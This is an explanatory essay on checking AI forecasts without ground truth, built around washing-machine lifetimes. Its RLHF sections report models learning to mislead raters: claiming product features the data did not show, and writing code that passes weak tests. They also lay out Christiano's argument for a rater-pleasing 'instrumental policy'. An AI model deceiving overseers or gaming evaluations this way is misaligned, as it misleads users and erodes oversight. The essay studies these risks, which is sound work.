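# Checking AI predictions when people have no ground truth to compare them with

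## What it means to have no ground truth

People usually test a machine-learning system by comparing its predictions with the ground truth, the actual values of the quantities it predicts. For some predictions nobody knows the ground truth, and sometimes nobody even has an informed guess. Supervising a system in these cases is part of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The overseer is the person, or the weaker AI system standing in for a person, who must decide whether a prediction is acceptable.

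Suppose a manufacturer launches a new washing machine and asks an AI system how long the machine will last. The system predicts that half the units will last at least 12 years. A buyer wants to know whether the machine is worth its price, an engineer wants to know whether the design is sound, and a rater has to grade the answer to help train the system. None of them has any basis for saying 8 or 16 years instead.

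Knowing how long past machines lasted is little help in checking the system's prediction of 12 years, even though 12 sounds about right. *Durability of washing machines under real life conditions* (Stamminger, Bues and colleagues, 2020) cites survey results in which discarded machines were between 1 and 40 years old, with an average of 12. But half of them were under 10 years old, and a fifth had not reached 5. A few very old machines pull up that average, whereas the system's 12 is a median, which is a stronger claim. Lifetimes also change over time. *Are lifetimes of big appliances really shrinking?* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2025) reports that the life of a washing machine in Norway fell from 19.2 to 10.6 years over the decades after 1950, probably because families went from two washes a week to eight. Those figures are themselves estimates, which Krych and Pettersen (2025) worked out from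 sales and ownership. Someone who has read all of this knows roughly how long washing machines have lasted, but still cannot choose between 8, 12 and 16 years for a design that nobody has owned.

### Why the truth is missing

The most obvious problem is the delay before anyone can know the true answer. If the median really is 12 years, nobody can confirm it until about 12 years after the sale. Of the four situations described below, this is the only one in which waiting is enough, but by then the buyer has long since bought a machine and the manufacturer has probably stopped making the model. Laboratory tests can shorten the wait a little. The test that Stamminger and colleagues ran took 697 working hours for two machines and represented about two years of household use. A European standard, *EN 50731:2025* (2025), now sets out a method for measuring the reliability of household washing machines,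 but a measurement method does not provide a record of what happened in people's homes.

Some predictions are about outcomes that nobody ever observes. If a family renovates its kitchen and scraps a machine that still works, nobody can find out how much longer it would have lasted. Its age at that point is only a lower bound on its lifetime, which statisticians call a censored observation. Such cases are common. Umweltbundesamt (2020), the German Environment Agency, found that people replace a growing number of appliances in working order, and Norwegian SciTech News reports that Norwegians discard roughly 40% of their ovens while they still function. The share is probably smaller for washing machines, since 69% of the consumers in a survey that Stamminger and colleagues cite had discarded theirs because of a defect. A prediction therefore has to specify which kind of lifetime it means before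 anyone can score it. Engineers distinguish technical lifetime, which runs until the machine fails, from functional lifetime, which also depends on circumstances around the machine. The 12 years in the example refer to technical lifetime.

A third situation is the counterfactual one. The engineer may ask how long a unit would have lasted with a different bearing, but waiting shows only how long it lasted with the bearing it had. The manufacturer can compare large groups of units built with each bearing, but this gives only an average difference, not the answer for that unit. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a similar legal example, in which a court jails a suspect and nobody can check a prediction that he would have reoffended.

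Finally, the truth may already exist but be hidden. When Stamminger's team took apart one of their two test machines, they found a hole in the door gasket that could have let water out during a wash with a high water level. The machine had finished its 450 cycles without losing any function. Waiting for a leak might also have exposed the hole, but opening the machine was more direct. Even taking a machine apart does not always reveal what went wrong. The other machine gave off white smoke after test 387, and neither a technician nor a full dismantling of the tub revealed a cause.

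Several of these can apply to a single prediction at once. In a batch of new machines, some will fail in year 14, some will be scrapped in year 6 while still working, and some already have a bad seal.

### A missing outcome and a missing opinion

People supervise forecasts with unknown outcomes all the time, so none of this yet explains why the washing machine is such a hard case for an overseer. A doctor, for example, might read a system's estimate that a patient has a 90% chance of being alive in a year. She can't know whether the patient will survive, but she has treated many similar patients, so her own estimate is worth comparing with the system's. If hers is 40%, the gap is a reason to look again at the scan, or at the system.

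In the washing-machine case that second opinion is missing too. The buyer would have accepted 8, and would have accepted 16. Bayes' rule shows how little the approval is then worth. After an overseer approves a prediction, the odds that it is right equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of approval if the prediction is right, divided by the probability of approval if it is wrong. An overseer who would approve 70% of such predictions in either case supplies a ratio of 0.7/0.7, which is 1, and the odds stay where they were. (Training on that approval makes matters worse, since it can reward answers for sounding right.)

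People can also know the outcome but be unable to judge the individual decisions that led to it. Chess engines, for example, play far better than people. As Fluri and colleagues point out, anyone can see who won a game, but people cannot say whether a particular move was the right one.

"No opinion" is a slight exaggeration, because an engineer can reject a median of six months or ninety years for the washing machine. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) builds on this kind of weak knowledge in tasks that exceed any single expert's ability. It uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without giving the right one, to derive an unbiased estimate of how well a system performs. This helps when specialists can each rule out some of the options, but it helps less with the washing machine, where nobody can rule out any of the options in dispute.

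### Expert labels

A panel of engineers' best figure is still a judgement, even if people treat it as the truth. Developers treat judgements in a similar way when they train a system on labels that experts supply, and they often call those labels ground truth. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) warn against training and evaluating tools on what they call experts' "know-what". They spent 11 months watching managers at a large health care organisation try out five AI tools that came with impressive performance figures. Several did extremely poorly, they report in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. They advise managers to find out where the labels came from. One of their examples is a hiring tool that learns from past applicants whom somebody has marked as good or not good. Those marks are judgements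 about people, and a tool can reproduce them perfectly even when they are wrong.

A system can match experts' labels much more often than it is correct. If the labels on a yes-or-no question are correct 80% of the time and a system matches them 95% of the time, its developers will report 95% accuracy. Its true accuracy is between 75% and 85%, depending on how often it is right when it disagrees with the labels. Without ground truth, nobody can calculate this range, because nobody knows how often the labels are correct.

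For the washing machine, the most likely label is the lifetime the design team aimed for. Umweltbundesamt's *Lifetime of electrical appliances becoming shorter* notes that manufacturers plan for a certain product lifetime. Scoring the system against that number would measure how well it predicts the planned lifetime.

### Scoring predictions once the truth is in

A prediction's resolution is the moment when its outcome becomes known and the prediction can be scored. For lifetimes, a median is only one point on a survival curve, which gives the probability that a unit still works after each length of time. Many different curves pass through 50% at year 12. The table shows two made-up examples, the first for a machine that wears out with age and the second for a machine that has the same risk of failure every year.

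| Years after purchase | Still working, if wear builds up | Still working, if risk is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 89% |
| 5 | 89% | 75% |
| 8 | 73% | 63% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 29% | 40% |

Out of 1,000 units, about 20 fail in the first two years on the first curve and about 110 on the second. That difference would matter a lot to a manufacturer that offers a two-year warranty, but the statement "half will last 12 years" doesn't show it. The curve also replaces one vague question about lifetime with a yes-or-no question for each year, which is easy to score.

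The usual tool is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A system that gives a unit a 60% chance of working at year 10 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the unit works then and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it has failed. If 60% of such units really survive, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% would raise the expected score to 0.33, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because stating the real probability gives the best expected score. Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

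We learn almost nothing from a single case, though. At year 12 the headline prediction is a 50% probability that the unit still works, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether the unit works or not. At year 10, an accurate forecast of 60% beats a default 50% by only 0.01 on average, while its score for any one unit is either 0.16 or 0.36. It takes 384 independent units for that advantage to reach two standard errors. Units of one model aren't independent, because they share a bearing and a gasket, and if the bearing is bad they fail together. Ten thousand of them will establish the median life for that model, but they count as little more than one case when we judge whether the system can forecast the life of new designs.

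Predictions are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To measure calibration, Bowman and colleagues sorted predictions into five bins centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%, compared each centre with the share of correct answers in the bin, and averaged the differences. If 39% of the answers in the 42% bin are correct, that bin adds an error of 3 points. Measuring calibration also takes many cases, because each bin needs enough of them. With ten cases at 70%, the observed share will commonly be off by 14 or 15 points by chance, and with a hundred cases by 4 or 5.

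A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. A system that gave every washing machine on the market the same historical survival curve could be well calibrated but unable to tell a good machine from a bad one. Accuracy and calibration can even diverge, as they did in an experiment by Bowman's team.

### Sandwiching experiments

That experiment follows a design for studying oversight without waiting for predictions to resolve. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more. The less knowledgeable group uses an oversight method to try to get reliable work from the model. The experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. One of her examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in only one of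 them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who cannot fully specify the software they want. It measures a method's effect by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with it.

Bowman's team tried a relaxed version in 2022, using stored answers instead of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. On the exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the best version of the model alone got 66%, and people with the model got 75%. Calibration error rose from 6 points for people alone to 12 with the model. When the participants' pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time.

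This is decent evidence that people can extract good answers from an unreliable assistant, but as evidence about washing machines it has a gap, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which removed a main difficulty of real oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. Even in a strict sandwiching experiment, where participants never see the correct answers, the experimenter still has them. The researchers needed the correct answers to find that answers given with 99% confidence were right only 81% of the time. Without them, participants would have been just as confident, and nobody would have recorded the error rate.

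Whether researchers have the answers also affects which tasks they choose. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether AI models could pick the sounder of two research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and the paper calls its accuracies optimistic because real proposals have several interrelated weaknesses and no version without them for comparison. It adds that nobody can judge some design choices without building both versions.

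Cotra sees no particular reason for a method that works in several domains, and for supervisors at several levels of skill, to stop working when the model passes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That seems fair for a small step past the experts, but not for predicting the median life of an untried machine, because there is no best human for the model to be slightly above. More generally, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it is hard to verify that an oversight method works when people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for it. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called it "a big open question" whether judges trained where answers can be checked will work on harder and more alien questions. That question remains unanswered in practice.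 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such an oversight protocol in production.

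## What training rewards when people cannot judge the answer

Developers use people's judgements to train AI systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' opinions of a system's answers determine how the system changes. Raters who have no basis for choosing between answers of 8, 12 and 16 years still produce ratings, and the training uses those ratings like any others.

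### How the true lifetime drops out of training

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Suppose a rater asks it how long a newly designed washing machine will last, and it produces two answers. One gives a median of 12 years and confidently explains why the motor should last. The other gives a range of 7 to 17 years and points out that nobody has owned this design yet. The rater immediately picks the answer that seems better, and other raters do the same for thousands of pairs.

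The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number r, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' choices. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If 80% of raters prefer the confident answer, its reward must exceed the other answer's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn more reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting away from the starting model. The optimal adjustment multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training will give the confident one 16 times as often as the other afterwards, or about 94% of the time,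 though only 80% of raters preferred it.

This calculation doesn't use the machine's actual lifetime. If the bearing is bad and the real median is 8 years, the raters still make the same choices and the model still learns to answer 12. The actual lifetime could affect what the model learns only if a rater knew something about it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training raises the reward model's score, and developers usually check progress by asking people again whether they approve of the answers. Training can still improve accuracy, for instance if raters like careful reasoning and careful reasoning leads to better predictions. But that improvement is a side effect, and it lasts only while the answers people like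 are also the more accurate ones.

### Christiano's argument about inaccessible information

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this problem would remain even if raters were careful. He calls information accessible if trainers can check it directly, even if only once during training, or get it by transfer, and inaccessible otherwise. Transfer works when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also correctly answers one that trainers can't check. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next year, but Christiano doesn't know whether such long-term predictions are accessible (discussed in the next section).

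One of his examples fits the washing machine. A trainer can learn whether a machine will break tomorrow by waiting a day, so that information is accessible, but whether a component has damage that is hard to observe is not. A system trained only to predict completed test cycles could have scored perfectly on the machine with the damaged gasket without reporting the hole. Accessibility is a matter of degree, since taking a machine apart can reveal such damage.

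The next premise is that systems will learn inaccessible information because it helps them predict accessible things. A system that is very good at predicting breakdowns probably represents something like seal wear internally. Reporting seal wear in words is a separate skill that training has to reward. Trainers can reward correct answers only where they can check them. Elsewhere, as with seals they can't inspect, they can reward answers for being plausible and consistent.

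Christiano's worry is that a different policy does just as well under this arrangement. (A policy is the rule by which a trained system turns questions into answers.) Let L(x, y) be the penalty that training attaches to answer y on question x. What he calls the instrumental policy always gives the answer with the lowest penalty, so for every question

L(x, instrumental answer) ≤ L(x, honest answer).

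On checkable questions, the instrumental policy answers truthfully because the truth scores best, so good results there can't distinguish it from an honest policy. On the remaining questions, it outscores the honest policy whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to people. Suppose the system estimates a median of 8 years, but raters would rate that answer 4.1 out of 5 and would rate an answer of 12 years at 4.6. The honest policy answers 8 and scores half a point less than the instrumental policy, which answers 12.

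The last premise is that the instrumental policy may be easier to learn than an honest one. An honest policy needs extra machinery to translate what the system has learned into true statements about seals, bearings and everything else people can't check. The instrumental policy only has to replace each question with "Which answer will please the trainer?", and a capable system already knows a lot about that.

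If the argument's premises hold, good scores are no evidence of honesty on the questions where honesty matters most. But it doesn't follow that a system will learn the instrumental policy, because a weak system that predicts its raters badly would score worse by trying it.

### Replies and possible escapes

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restates the problem using an imagined world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a model to predict where the planets will appear, since they can check the predictions by observing the sky. If they also wanted the model to explain planetary motion, they could only reward explanations for being short and plausible, and many short, plausible explanations are false.

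Flint concludes that the problem comes from building systems by search, where developers set up a test and look for whatever scores well on it. He compares this to a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of all shapes and another only grades them. People build aeroplanes and microwaves by design instead, and he would like AI developers to rely more on design too. Christiano replied that search currently works much better than design in AI, although he hoped that AI systems might one day do the designing. Another reader pointed out that even a fully understood system becomes partly opaque once it reads a book and learns something its designers never put in. This seems right for the washing machine example. Engineers could write a forecasting program they understood line by line, but its 12-year prediction would still rest on patterns it had learned from past machines.

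Another objection in the same discussion is that the system may have no hidden knowledge to report. People predicted movements in the sky long before Newton, so a good predictor need not have discovered the real cause. A system could likewise arrive at 12 years by averaging similar models, without representing the state of any seal. An honest answer would then mostly describe its uncertainty. But raters can still prefer the confident number, so training can still reward it over the honest answer.

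Christiano himself listed several possible escapes and had limited confidence in all of them:

- Weak systems may start out answering straightforwardly. If behaviour changes gradually during training, trainers could use an earlier version of the system to help check the next one.
- People might learn enough about a system's internal workings to tell which policy it follows. (Getting a system to report what it has learned later became a research problem of its own, eliciting latent knowledge.)
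- The instrumental policy has to work out what is true and then also work out what to say, so plain honesty takes less computation. Training could favour cheap policies, but doing that across the board would probably cost too much performance.
- Two systems that cannot communicate might find the truth the easiest story to agree on. Christiano thought this particular scheme unlikely to work.
- Trainers could keep a system ignorant of how they train it. He distrusted this as security by obscurity, and thought it especially likely to fail as systems learn more about the world.
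- Perhaps systems will not build up much important inaccessible knowledge, because people can justify most interesting conclusions by explicit reasoning or find good enough checkable stand-ins.

He also called the whole argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that somebody would find a solution in one of its gaps. Researchers can test the argument by training systems on ratings from people, or simulated people, who can't see the truth.

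### An early experiment and a dispute

Wen's team tried this in 2024 on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers but the human evaluators had little time to find them. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program.

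After RLHF, human approval of the models' outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the setup, while correctness barely improved. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% on both tasks. In a second QuALITY run, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, the rate rose similarly, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

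By Bayes' rule, evaluators' approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which they approve correct answers, divided by the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Even if evaluators had approved every correct QuALITY answer, their approval would have multiplied those odds by only about 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards.

The programming task suggests how this can happen. Evaluators often judged programs by writing a few simple tests, so the researchers trained the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests in each problem. After training, some wrong programs passed all the tests evaluators wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations, a method close to one of Christiano's escapes. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model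 that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the team's method did little better than chance on this model.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute much of this evidence. They inspected the code and found that the QuALITY reward model never received the story that the questions were about. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

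The re-analysis also has limits. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. The newer model or its prompting must therefore account for part of the difference. They do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products that optimise for users' reactions.

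Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting off long texts is common practice, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check long documents either.

The QuALITY result now looks like weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would normally give the model and its judge the information they need. With the washing machine, that information doesn't exist. The rater can't look up the machine's lifetime, and the system may lack the facts needed to predict it. Missing information, which critics regard as a bug in the experiment, is close to the normal condition for this kind of prediction. When the critics ran the experiment with the text missing, the newer model learned hardly anything about which answers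 were right.

### A shopping assistant that buyers cannot check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *RLHS*, training language models as shopping assistants in an invented online marketplace. Each customer sees three versions of a product, such as a television, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. A table lists eight attributes for each version, with some entries marked as not specified. Only the assistant can read the table, so the customer has to ask.

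Because the researchers wrote the table, they could compute the true value of each purchase to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If a customer requires an 8K television and the cheapest costs $1,438, buying that one scores 1 and buying another 8K model for $1,860 scores 0.77.

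A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and made the 10,000 comparisons used for training. To check the model's choices, the researchers asked people to make the same comparisons in ten scenarios, which is a small sample. The majority agreed with the model in all ten.

When the simulated customers judged the service right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training and true utility fell. One model, Llama-2-7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71, with satisfaction measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero utility, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that failed their one absolute requirement. In one conversation, a trained assistant recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest 8K option, though the table did not specify its resolution.

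In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used models from the same project to examine what the training had changed. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied only whether the feature the customer wanted was listed as present, absent or unspecified. Another language model then classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the Llama-3-8B assistant claimed that the feature was present.

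| What the assistant's table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim that the feature was present when this was true as when it was false. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. Buyers who relied on the assistant lost most of the information in its answers but found them more satisfying.

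The row for unspecified features is the closest to the washing machine example, because the assistant itself had no answer. It acknowledged the uncertainty in 62.3% of these cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions to estimate their internal beliefs, and concluded that training had made them less committed to reporting the truth without making them much more confused about it. This roughly fits Christiano's argument. The evidence is indirect, however, because a multiple-choice answer is also a response to a question and may not reveal what the model has learned.

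The experiment can't show how often commercial systems behave this way, because the models were small and the developers of a real assistant would probably notice if most of its customers returned their televisions. They would take much longer to notice if customers only became dissatisfied with a product after 12 years.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* addresses this problem with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which postpones the rating. After the conversation, a language model simulates the customer buying the television, taking it home and discovering whether it has 8K resolution. The customer then rates the service.

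An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. A simulated outcome comes from a separate model of the world, which doesn't need the conversation as input. The assistant gains nothing by persuading a customer that a television has 8K resolution if the simulated television doesn't have it.

With this change, Llama-2-7B's average utility rose from −0.71 to 0.18, while satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41. Utility still reached 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, less accurate model. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a test of spotting fabricated answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight.

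The researchers then recruited 200 people online, each of whom used one of the two trained assistants in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
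|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost equal immediate ratings. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, its ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility.

This is an impressive result for televisions, but the simulation worked because the researchers' table already contained the facts that customers would later discover. Even the less accurate simulator only had to infer what followed from recorded attributes. The table has no entry for the lifetime of the new washing machine. To simulate a family using it until it fails, a model has to predict when it will fail, which is the prediction the overseer wanted to check.

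Liang and colleagues prove that ratings come closer to ideal ones as the simulated future gets longer, because less of what matters to the customer lies beyond its end. A long-lived appliance therefore needs a very long simulation. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, a three-year simulation leaves out up to 73% of the total possible value to the customer, and a thirteen-year one still leaves out up to 25%. Lengthening the simulation is easy, but each extra year relies more on guesses about wear.

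Hindsight simulation could still bring the system's stated prediction closer to its best estimate. If the system's model of the world implies 8 years, and raters see simulated machines fail at around 8 years, the system no longer gets a better rating by answering 12 because it sounds better. This addresses the incentive that Christiano describes, as long as the simulator has not learned to produce outcomes that raters like.

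Training on simulated outcomes does not correct errors in the simulator's estimates. Suppose the simulator gives a machine a 50% chance of surviving to year 12, but the real median lifetime is 8 years. If wear builds up as in the earlier example, only about 20% of machines will last 12 years. Scoring the system against simulated outcomes with the Brier score would teach it to answer 50%. Against real machines, that answer would have an expected score of 0.25, worse than the 0.16 for an answer of 20%. Further training on the same simulator would not reveal the error.

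## Testing the system on cases whose answers are known

Real outcomes can expose errors that tests in a simulator miss, and for old washing machines those outcomes are already known. In a backtest, the manufacturer gives the system only the information people had in 2011, asks what share of each model then on sale will still work after 12 years, and scores the answers against what happened to those machines. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers would ideally ask about the future and wait, but that this takes too long for anyone who wants to compare new systems quickly.

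Units of the same machine model share faults, so the manufacturer would probably need to test the system on a few hundred models to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. If the manufacturer can find that many, a good score is much better evidence that the system predicts well than a rater's approval, but only if the system doesn't already know the answers and the old machines resemble the new one.

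### Outcomes the system remembers

Suppose one of the product models sold in 2011 became notorious for bearings that failed early. The 2025 text used to train a language model may include complaints about those bearings. Its prediction of early failures would then be based partly on reports of the outcome, a problem researchers call leakage.

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and researchers often assume that the data contains nothing from after that date. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are only a guideline. They asked a version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because the press was already discussing a November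 visit in October.

Even a faint memory of the outcome improves a forecast's score a lot. Suppose a forecast made without any memory of the outcome gives a unit a 40% chance of working at year 12. If the unit does work, the Brier score is 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general formula. A memory that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of its Brier score, which is 51% when w = 0.3.

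They tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes to a language model. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes for only one copy. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is as much as an accurate forecast of 60% gains over a default 50%. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.063. The improvement was also 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions. In the case of washing machines, leakage would therefore help most in predicting the failures that were unexpected and got a lot of press, which are the ones a buyer would most want a forecaster to catch.

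The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, since memory can help only with the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have remembered an outcome, but four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training data ends than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from memory, so equal scores before and after the cutoff wouldn't rule out leakage either.

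Their solution is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff. Genuine forecasts should get worse gradually as events get further from the training data, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. In the experiment with planted outcomes, performance fell by 0.052 at the boundary for the copy that had read them and by 0.012 for the copy that hadn't. They also found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time. This isn't conclusive, because one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions and a comparison with other companies' models showed no significant drop. Three other leading models showed no significant drop either, but the method could have missed effects of 0.05 or more.

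This method doesn't work for the machines from 2011, because all 12 years of their history come before a current model's training cutoff. Training a new model only on data from 2011 or earlier would avoid this problem, but as Zhang and Stadie point out, such a model can't replace the one people want to check.

### Later information in searches and records

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and in a backtest the search has to exclude anything published after the simulated date. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines do this badly. One article dated 14 January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, so a product page from 2011 could carry a review from 2019.

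The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and excluded everything after 2019, they got results about American politics, although the date became famous only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Even if all the pages were old, a search engine from 2025 had chosen them. A simple keyword search over an archive of old pages would avoid most of this problem, but it would also find fewer useful pages.

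A statistical program that the manufacturer trains only on its own records can't draw on news reports or a search engine, but those records can include information from after the time of the prediction. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) predicted how long battery cells would last. With capacity measurements from early cycles, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in lifetimes (R² = 0.81). Adding features from the whole ageing record raised R² to 0.99.

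One of the added features was the "knee", the point at which a cell's capacity starts to fall quickly. The knee came at 13.4 cycles on average and the end of life at 14.6, so anyone who knows when the knee came almost knows when the cell's life ended. (The researchers constructed these cycles as units for comparing datasets, and they don't correspond to single charges.) Pregowska and Marynowicz acknowledge this, and treat 0.99 as an upper bound that no real forecast could reach. In washing-machine records, the date of the last repair would have a similar effect.

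### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can give away an answer by including only questions that have already been resolved. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question that was reasonable in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer is known because she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. A system given the test's date can therefore work out that the answer must be no.

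The same thing happens if the manufacturer tests the system only on old models with a known median life. The manufacturer can know a model's median life only after half the units have failed, so every 2011 model on its list has a median of 15 years or less. A system could improve its score by never predicting more than 15 years, but it would then be wrong about the most durable machines.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in published tests. One set contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have resolved that question so early, so a model could answer it without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this fault, as did at least 10% of those in another set.

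Other researchers had used language models to write questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without giving it any news, and it answered up to 80% of the multiple-choice ones correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A similar model got only 55% and 59% on yes-or-no questions that people had written for two forecasting sites.

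They have no proof that published forecasting systems used these shortcuts. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A washing machine manufacturer can do this fairly easily by asking whether a unit sold in 2011 still worked at year 12, since either answer could be known by now.

### Cases with unknown outcomes

Even then, the manufacturer won't know the answer for every unit. Many owners will have thrown out a working machine, and others will never report what happened. The manufacturer knows best the lifetimes of machines that broke down, which are a biased sample. Suppose a model's true median life is 12 years and wear builds up as in the earlier example. After 15 years, about 34% of the units still work, and the median life of the 66% that failed is only about 9 years. If the manufacturer tested the system on failed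 units alone, an answer of 9 would look right and the correct answer of 12 would look too high.

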